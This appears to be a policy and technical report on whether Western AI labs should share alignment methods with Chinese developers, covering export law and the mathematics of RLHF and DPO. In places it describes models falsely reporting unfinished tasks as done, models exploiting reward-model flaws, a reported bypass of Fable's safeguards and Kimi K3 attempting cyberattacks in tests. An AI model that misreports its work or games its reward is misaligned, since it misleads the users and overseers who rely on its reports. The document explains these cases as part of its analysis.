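# Whether Western labs should share alignment techniques with Chinese AI developers

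## The question, the parties and the basic terms

Alignment techniques are methods of training, testing or supervising an AI model so that it does what its developers and users intend and avoids serious harm. American and British labs developed many of the techniques now in general use. Chinese companies build models that trail the American ones by months, and people all over the world download and run these Chinese models. Researchers, company executives and officials disagree about whether Western labs should help Chinese developers align them.

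In practice, a lab faces the question one method at a time. Suppose a company in San Francisco finds a training method that makes its models much less likely to report a task as finished when it isn't. The company can publish the method for every developer to use, including its American rivals, explain it privately to engineers at one Chinese developer, or keep it as a trade secret. The choice would be fairly easy if the method only made models honest, but a model that reports its failures accurately is also a better programming assistant, and customers will pay more for it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses the term "capability externalities" for cases like this, where a safety method makes a model more useful or powerful as a side effect.

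### The parties

The most relevant Western companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI division, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Meta and Mistral, which is based in Paris, also train large models. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China and describe the American lead as a national security imperative, yet both have called for cooperation with China on safety. Anthropic has also written that the main task for America and its allies is "to avoid squandering our advantage".

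The Chinese side is more crowded. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sets three American companies at the frontier against a changing cast of dozens in China. Four names come up most often:

- DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, was little known until early 2025, when its success wiped about a trillion dollars off American technology shares.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models and, according to Brookings, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years.
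- Moonshot AI, of Beijing, makes the Kimi models and released Kimi K3 in July 2026.
- Z.ai makes the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put its 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion.

ByteDance and Tencent also build large models, and newcomers keep arriving. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa describes three big companies from other parts of Chinese technology that are now developing language models from scratch. The number of developers matters for sharing because a private briefing for DeepSeek would not reach Moonshot, and an arrangement that covered only today's leading companies might miss next year's.

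Many of these companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. American firms use these models, so a badly aligned Chinese model can already affect users outside China.

The Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed research institute that trains its own models and publishes research on AI safety. It is an obvious candidate for a Western lab seeking a Chinese counterpart, but its state backing raises the concern that shared knowledge could reach the Chinese state.

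The two governments are also parties. The US government restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests both Chinese and American models. A think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has issued voluntary safety commitments, and Bucknall and colleagues note that several leading Chinese developers have signed them. Relations between the governments are poor; ABC News reported in September 2026 that the US accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, while China accuses the US of seeking a monopoly.

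### How developers build a model, and where alignment comes in

Building a language model starts with pretraining. The developer takes a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and has it predict the next word (or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions like it. It is about as likely to continue a dangerous recipe as a harmless one.

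Fine-tuning is further training that turns this raw model into something people can use. The developer first trains it on examples of good answers. Preference fine-tuning usually follows. People, or another model, judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of preference fine-tuning, and Bucknall and colleagues give it as their example of a safety technique with a capability externality. Developers also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

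Many alignment techniques are part of fine-tuning. Others are added around the finished model, such as filters that block dangerous requests or software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. The idea behind a technique may fit into a few pages, which makes it far easier to pass on than a data centre. Making the technique work also takes tacit know-how, such as which data to leave out or when to stop training. Engineers learn this by experience, and it is often missing from the published paper.

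Distillation dominates the public debate, but a lab could take either side on it and still be undecided about sharing its alignment techniques. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities, and it can happen without the first developer's consent. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua, points out in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that the legal status of distillation is ambiguous and that American firms have used similar methods among themselves. Xiao objects to treating it as a national security matter.

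Developers and governments also need to know whether a model can help someone cause serious harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or making a pathogen. A test for this is called a dangerous-capability evaluation. In July 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers gave the model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far it could get towards a working attack on each. They also tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete break-in requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

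Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing through any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so through 20 on average. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so that success shows a threat to small, weakly protected systems but little more.

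In the same exercise, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the result doesn't compare the two sides' safeguards. It does show that what a model can do and what it will agree to do are separate measurements. Sharing an alignment technique is mostly an attempt to change what a model will agree to do, and much of the dispute is over how often it also changes what the model can do.

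### How far apart the best models are

Most estimates put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. The usual method is to find the first American model that reached a Chinese model's test scores and count the months between the two releases. On this basis, CAISI judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 lagged by about eight months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, though its data stop in December 2025. A later Epoch AI comparison found that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That comparison sorts models by openness, not country, but it is relevant to China because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models.

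Other estimates give the gap as a percentage, which sounds much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in a state-run newspaper, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Stanford University's AI Index had put it at 2.7 percent in the spring, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These percentages can be consistent with the estimates in months. If the top score rises by only about 3 percent in half a year, a model 3 percent behind is also about half a year behind.

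The choice of task also makes a large difference. Kimi K3 was far behind in the cyber tests, but it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, which means programming what a user sees on a web page (Axios, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026).

How the gap is changing is less certain than its size. CAISI saw it widening in its May report, while The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed to independent measurements in which it had stayed roughly constant. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine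 months behind. A fair estimate for December 2026 seems to be a lag of four to nine months in general ability and a longer one in offensive cyber work.

### What counts as cooperation, and the forms sharing can take

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration, which involve very different degrees of contact. Coordination means that parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and pursue them independently and in parallel. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU affirmed shared intentions for AI without undertaking any joint work. Collaboration means working together on a shared goal, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they ran a joint testing exercise. American and Chinese labs that each promise to test for cyber risks are coordinating, but if they write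 the tests together, they are collaborating, and each learns something about how the other works.

A lab may explain a technique to a Chinese developer and get nothing back. This one-way sharing fits neither definition neatly, but Bucknall and colleagues count it as cooperation. They expect it where the transfer serves the leader's own interests and is technically feasible.

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, like the meeting on AI that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts. Track II talks, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety between Western and Chinese scientists, involve only private experts. People at a Track II meeting can speak more freely than officials, but they can't commit a government to anything, and those who work for a company still have to protect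 its secrets.

Sharing can take several forms, which differ in how much they convey and who receives it. A published paper is available to everyone and can't be withdrawn, but it usually leaves out the tacit know-how. Code and data convey more. Inspect, the UK institute's software for running evaluations, saves users from building their own, and a ready-made set of human judgements about answers would spare a developer one of the more expensive parts of preference fine-tuning.

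Sharing test results is narrower than sharing alignment techniques. The published findings on Kimi K3 gave Moonshot evidence that its safeguards were weak, but not a method for strengthening them. The tests themselves can be more sensitive than the scores. Bucknall and colleagues warn that evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve national security information that could leak to a partner.

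In a private technical briefing, engineers from one lab explain a technique to engineers from another and answer their questions. The first lab chooses its audience, and the answers cover much of what a paper omits. But the answers can also reveal more than the lab intended, and it has little control over where the knowledge goes next.

In joint research, people from both sides work on the same problem for months. This is already common among academics. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Staff exchanges probably transfer the most knowledge, since a visiting researcher sees how a lab works day to day and takes the skills home.

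Supporters of sharing argue that an accident with a badly aligned Chinese model, or misuse of one, could hurt people far outside China, so Western labs make their own countries safer by helping to prevent such harm. Opponents argue that many alignment techniques also make models more capable and that the exchange itself exposes secrets, so sharing could strengthen a rival with no assurance that its developers would use the help for safety.

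## What is already public, what labs hold back, and what US law restricts

Chinese models have for years used many of the alignment techniques a Western lab might share, because Western researchers published them. Chinese companies usually release a technical report with each major model, and these reports name the training methods and cite the Western papers behind them. Sharing would therefore mostly involve what the papers left out and newer, unpublished methods.

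### Western methods in Chinese models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, sets out the basic method of RLHF. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how they applied it to GPT-3. Alibaba followed OpenAI's steps closely, according to its first Qwen technical report, from September 2023. It fine-tuned the model on example conversations, trained a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and used its scores to train the first. The reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also came from an OpenAI paper.

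Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, spread faster. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (May 2023) as a simpler alternative that needs no separate scoring model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. About seven months later, DeepSeek reported using it in its first large language model, and Alibaba used it for Qwen2 in 2024.

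The third case is constitution-style training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers against a written list of principles. A model also replaced human judges in deciding which of two answers was less harmful. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model cites this paper and describes using V3's own judgements, settled by voting, as feedback on questions with no checkable answer. Anthropic designed the method mainly to reduce harm, but DeepSeek credits the approach with better results on subjective evaluations, which is a gain in the general quality of answers. A developer can evidently adopt a safety method for purposes other than safety.

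### Methods and co-authors from China

Western researchers have also learned from Chinese safety work. In ordinary preference fine-tuning, a judge gives one overall verdict on two answers, which mixes helpfulness with harm. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University asked judges to compare helpfulness and harm separately. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trained the language model to maximize its helpfulness score while keeping its average harm score below a limit.

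Training maximises R − λC, where R is the expected reward, C is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit, and λ is the weight on the penalty. The weight rises while the model is over the limit and falls once it is under, so nobody has to guess the right balance in advance. The team tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a model that Stanford researchers had built on Meta's LLaMA, and released its code and data. A related Peking University dataset, BeaverTails, has safety labels for more than 300,000 question-and-answer pairs. Rosati and colleagues in Canada used it in *Representation Noising* (2024) to test a defence against fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards.

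DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation, from a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, has spread more widely. The algorithm grades each answer against other answers to the same question, so it does not need the extra network that PPO uses. Western groups, including the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, have adopted it. It is a general training algorithm, useful for both alignment and problem-solving.

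Joint papers carry knowledge in both directions. American AI safety researchers have co-authored more with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country since 2017, when China overtook Britain. Bucknall and colleagues excluded 2023 and 2024 because the records were incomplete, so their data end before most of the restrictions described below.

Companies have provided a channel too. Microsoft founded Microsoft Research Asia in China in 1998. Bucknall and colleagues recount that a team there introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that made very deep neural networks much easier to train. The lab's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

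### What labs keep private

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) marked a turn towards secrecy at OpenAI. The company gave no details of how it had built its dataset or trained the model, citing both competition and safety. Western labs still publish a good deal of alignment research, but they tend to publish the ideas without the materials.

Anthropic released preference data in 2022 containing about 170,000 human comparisons of answers, and anyone can train on it. The comparisons behind its current products are private, as are the detailed instructions to the people who made them. Labs also say little about their reward models, the scoring models at the centre of RLHF. They rarely disclose how large the reward model was, how often they retrained it, or how they weighed a helpful answer against a risky one.

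For some materials, secrecy has a safety purpose as well as a commercial one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, explains how to train filters that block dangerous requests and answers, using artificial examples generated from written rules. Someone who had the full training set for a working filter could use it to find requests that the filter had never seen. Secrecy also protects internal evaluation suites, because a developer who has the questions can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then mean little.

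Labs also keep most of their failed experiments private. A list of twenty ideas that didn't work might save a competitor months of computing time, and it would reveal which problems the first lab considers important. The last thing labs hold back is tacit know-how, which they may never have written down.

### Why a published recipe can be hard to reproduce

Small choices in the code can matter as much as the idea in the paper. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of PPO's advantage over the algorithm it replaced to programming details, such as how to rescale rewards, that PPO's inventors had presented as minor or hadn't mentioned. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues documented more than 20 such details in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) while trying to reproduce OpenAI's early RLHF work on summarising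 text.

Knowing when to stop training is another problem. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained against it for too long learns to exploit its mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a larger reward model to stand in for true human preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As training went on, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the "true" score rose at first and then fell. The turning point depends on the reward model's size and how much data it was trained on, so a developer with different data can't rely on the number of training steps in someone else's paper.

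Chinese researchers have dealt with some of these difficulties without private help. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* (2023), by Zheng, Dou and colleagues from Fudan University and ByteDance, examines why PPO training of language models so often breaks down and proposes a more stable version, with published code. A Western briefing would therefore probably save a capable Chinese developer little work on methods as old as RLHF, but it could save much more on a recent method, particularly one that depends on private data.

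### How US export rules treat a method

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main American controls on exports of civilian items with possible military uses. The EAR cover goods, software and "technology", which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as information necessary to develop, produce or use such items. An unpublished method for training an AI model seems to fit that description, since the model is software.

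Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) don't apply to unclassified technology or software once it is available to the public without limits on passing it on. Posting it on an open website or presenting it at a conference that the interested public can attend is enough. The exemption also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to a foreign co-author or journal reviewer, provided the author intends it to become public if the journal accepts it.

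The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* also exempts unpublished results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research here means research in science, engineering or mathematics that is ordinarily published and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. A company's research can qualify, even if the company briefly delays a paper to protect a patent. But once the company decides to keep a result proprietary, that result comes under the EAR if it is otherwise within their scope. Most of what AI labs withhold is proprietary in this sense.

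Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, exports include any transmission out of the United States and the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second kind is a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. Sending object code abroad is still an export. The rule also doesn't apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States, according to the Bureau's *Deemed exports*. A lab can therefore show its private methods to a Chinese engineer with a green card without a deemed-export licence, but it has to check whether it needs one for a Chinese colleague on a temporary visa.

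Many items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can go to most recipients without a licence. Whether one is required depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. In January 2025, the Biden administration added model weights, the trained parameters of a model, to the control list, but the rule did not cover training methods as such. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and the law firm Mayer Brown describes it as subject to a policy of non-enforcement.

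Stricter rules apply when the recipient is on the Entity List, a register of organisations that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. BIS added Z.ai, under its old name of Zhipu, and nine related companies in January 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), BIS accused them of helping China's military modernisation through advanced AI research. Anyone sending them an item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, needs a licence, and BIS starts from a presumption of refusal. An interagency committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

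The listing doesn't automatically reach every company in the group. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that would extend such restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, then suspended it for a year. In November 2026, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, a lab dealing with an affiliate that BIS hasn't named faces a less strict rule, though it could hardly ignore the risk that the parent would receive the material.

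### The same method sent in three ways

Suppose the San Francisco company from the previous section wants Z.ai to have its method for making models admit that a task is unfinished.

A US lab could post a paper and its code online. Both would then count as published and fall outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Z.ai is on the Entity List, but the list restricts only items subject to the EAR, so Z.ai's engineers could download both, as could the lab's American competitors.

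A private briefing releases nothing new if the engineers only walk through the published paper. But Z.ai would want to know which training examples the company removed, how it noticed that the model was faking completion and what it tried before the final version. If the company has kept those answers proprietary, they are probably technology under the EAR. Sharing them on a video call to Beijing would be an export, and sharing them with visiting Z.ai staff in San Francisco would be a deemed export. Either way the company would need a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse. The same briefing for a Chinese developer that isn't on the list would probably need no licence, unless the company knew of a prohibited use, such as work for Chinese military intelligence.

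Sending private code to Z.ai also requires a licence, and there is less room to dispute what counts as technology here because the EAR cover software directly. The company could avoid the requirement by first releasing the code to everyone, but it would then give up control over who benefits. The Entity List is therefore a serious obstacle for a lab that wants to help only Chinese safety teams and not its rivals at home.

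### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

The Commerce Department can quickly change these rules for a single company. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on the recipient immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

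The dispute began when a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, found a way around Fable's protections against misuse, according to Rozenshtein. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

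Lawyers questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown pointed to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests many members thought BIS lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* added that a user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, so Anthropic doesn't "release" any of them when the model answers a question. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23.

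Commerce relaxed the order for Mythos 5 on June 26, exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff. It ended the whole order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require it, according to S&P Global (2026).

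The order concerned finished models. Applying one to a private alignment method would raise fewer legal doubts, because sharing unpublished know-how clearly releases something. Commerce could plausibly use the same kind of letter to stop a briefing for a Chinese company outside the Entity List. It would have a much weaker case against a published paper, since one of its two legal grounds covers only items subject to the EAR. A lab planning a private exchange would be wise to ask Commerce first.

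### Bills and funding rules on joint research

Some members of Congress want to close the gap that publication leaves in US restrictions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* in January 2025, days after the market shock over DeepSeek. The bill would bar Americans from doing AI research with any Chinese university, laboratory or company, or transferring information about AI research to them. Violators would lose their federal contracts and grants and face fines of up to $100 million for companies and $1 million for individuals.

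The bill has no exception for safety research or published work, so an American who e-mailed a public paper on honesty training to a colleague at Tsinghua could be breaking the law. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could damage the American technical lead it aims to protect. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists one sponsor and no action since the Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

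Funding conditions have had more effect. A university can lose grants over joint research that export law permits. Defence law already bars the Pentagon from funding universities that do fundamental research with institutions on a list of problematic foreign bodies, according to the Association of American Universities. The Pentagon can still grant waivers case by case, according to the American Institute of Physics. In 2026 the Pentagon told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money, as Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. By October 19 the reviews had ended more than 80 collaborations, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. That count covers all subjects, and AI safety may be a small part of it.

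The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the computer science research at American universities, announced a similar policy in July 2026. According to Ohio State University's summary, lead researchers on NSF grants may not collaborate on the funded project with an organisation on any of 12 government lists, or accept a post or research money from one while the grant lasts. The NSF planned to start on October 1, 2026, and the lists include many Chinese universities and institutes, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities*. Researchers will have to certify that they comply. In *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, the law firm Steptoe warns of possible liability for false claims against the government.

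Congress has considered going further. The SAFE Research Act, which Representative John Moolenaar offered as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025), would deny federal research money to scientists whose collaborators have ties to a "hostile foreign entity". AAU reported that universities opposed it and that negotiators left it out of the defence act for fiscal 2026. A separate bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would apply a ban like the NSF's to research grants from every federal agency.

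These funding rules mainly affect universities, which probably produce most of the joint papers that Bucknall and colleagues counted. A company that pays for its own alignment research can ignore the rules unless it also takes federal research money or works with academics who do.

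## Why preference fine-tuning makes models both safer and more useful

Preference fine-tuning changes how often a model gives each answer it can already produce. A raw pretrained model can usually give a careful, sloppy or dangerous answer to the same request. People who compare answers tend to mark down both the sloppy and the dangerous ones, so training on their judgments makes both rarer. In *Topics for track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest and Williams (2024) use RLHF to illustrate how a conversation about safety could help a rival. Better control over a model's behavior lowers the risk it poses but also makes it more useful to whoever owns it.

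### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair some software, and it produces two answers with the same partial repair. Answer A includes a note that one test still fails, while answer B includes a claim that everything works. A labeller, someone the model's developer pays to compare answers, reads both and picks A. The developer uses thousands of such choices to train a reward model, which is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of a next word.

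Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out this standard procedure before proposing their shortcut, and the formulas here follow their account. The Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical tool for ranking things from paired comparisons, turns two rewards into the probability that a labeller prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

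The formula depends only on the gap between the rewards, because it equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Rewards of 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B give A a probability of about 0.73, and so do rewards of 11.2 and 10.2.

For each recorded choice, training penalises the reward model by −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If the model gives response A a reward of 1.2 and response B a reward of 0.2, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. If 73 labellers in 100 choose A, a gap of 1 between the two rewards gives the lowest average penalty.

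### Raising the reward while staying close to the start

The developer now trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a charge for drifting away from its starting point:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the request, y is an answer, π₀ is the model before this stage and π is the model in training. The first term is the average reward of π's answers. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far π has moved from π₀. This divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over π's answers, and it is zero if π has not changed. A larger β penalizes this movement more.

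Fine-tuning penalizes the model for moving too far from the starting model because the reward model was trained on answers much like the starting model's, and its scores become unreliable on different kinds of answers. The penalty also keeps the model from collapsing into a few stock answers that happen to score well.

The best possible policy (the field's word for a model's probabilities of giving each answer) has an exact formula:

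π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives the honest answer A 20 percent of the time and the false report B 80 percent, ignoring all other answers, and β is 0.5. Dividing the rewards by β gives 2.4 and 0.4, and their exponentials are about 11.02 and 1.49. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives about 2.20 and 1.19, which add up to about 3.40. This sum is Z(x), and dividing by it shows that the tuned model should give A about 65 percent of the time and B about 35 percent.

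The best policy still gives the worse answer about a third of the time because the penalty for drifting from the original model outweighs the benefit of always giving A. Always giving A would earn a reward of 1.2 minus a penalty of 0.80, for a net score of 0.40, almost exactly the score of the unchanged model. The 65–35 mixture scores 0.61. A lower β reduces the penalty for drifting. At a β of 0.1, the model should give A more than 99.9 percent of the time, compared with only 29 percent at a β of 2.

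Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model, since that would mean summing over every possible answer. Developers have instead approached the optimum by trial and error, usually with PPO. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters, over and over.

### How direct preference optimisation drops the reward model

DPO starts by turning the formula for the best policy around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

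r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term, Z, is the same for both answers to a request. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards, so Z cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could then write the penalty for the reward model directly in terms of the language model. With y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss is:

−E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)))]

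In the worked example, 0.5 × log(0.65 / 0.20) is 0.59 for A, and 0.5 × log(0.35 / 0.80) is −0.41 for B. The gap is 1, the same as the gap between the original rewards, so the shift in the model's probabilities can replace the reward model.

The DPO loss pushes hardest on pairs of answers that the model ranks the wrong way round. In experiments without this weighting, the model could degenerate. On models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding single-turn dialogues. It also needs no new answers from the model during training and little tuning of settings, so developers need much less of the tacit know-how that made RLHF hard to reproduce. A developer with good comparison data can make substantial progress using this loss alone.

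### The labels decide which values the model learns

These formulas work the same way whatever the request is about. A could be a refusal to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and B the instructions. A could also be code that runs correctly, and B code that crashes. Or the request could be a question about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, with A an answer that the Chinese Communist Party approves and B a historian's account. If labellers prefer A by the same margin and the starting probabilities are the same, the probability of A rises from 20 to 65 percent in every case.

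If we swap the labels, so that B earns 1.2 and A earns 0.2, the same calculation reduces the probability of A from 20 percent to about 3 percent. A model that sometimes refused the pathogen request now almost always supplies the instructions, though the algorithm has worked as well as before. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) calls RLHF "directly dual use" because a developer can use it to encourage respect for freedom and equality or adherence to Communist Party ideology.

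OpenAI once accidentally trained a model to produce the kind of text its labellers rated lowest. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a code change reversed the sign of the reward while the team was training a model to write cheerful text. That alone would probably have produced gibberish, but the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Because the labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

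The labels can improve a model only so much. In the example, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 7.4. If the starting model gave that answer once in 100,000 attempts, the tuned model would still give it less than once in 10,000. Preference fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, so a weak model stays fairly weak. A developer with a strong pretrained model has much more to gain.

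### InstructGPT

OpenAI's experiment with GPT-3 is the best-known evidence of how much preference fine-tuning can help. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful text. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 requests, some from OpenAI's customers and others made up by the contractors, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate these answers. For another 33,000 requests, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which is efficient because nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model with six billion parameters, then used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model to score highly on the reward model across 31,000 further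 requests.

The team called the resulting models InstructGPT and made them in three sizes. It tested them on requests from customers whose data it had kept out of training. Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. When the models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 had the prompt. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

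GPT-3 knew at least as much as the small InstructGPT, but much of its ability went unused on open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up more than half of customers' requests. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replies with three more story ideas, while the large InstructGPT starts telling the story. The final stage of the training that recovered this ability took, for the largest model, less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. US limits on chip sales are therefore a much smaller obstacle to this kind of training than to pretraining.

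The safety results were more mixed. On tasks that should use only the supplied text, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. This is to be expected, because the team prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm during training. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that models are also easier to misuse when they follow intentions better.

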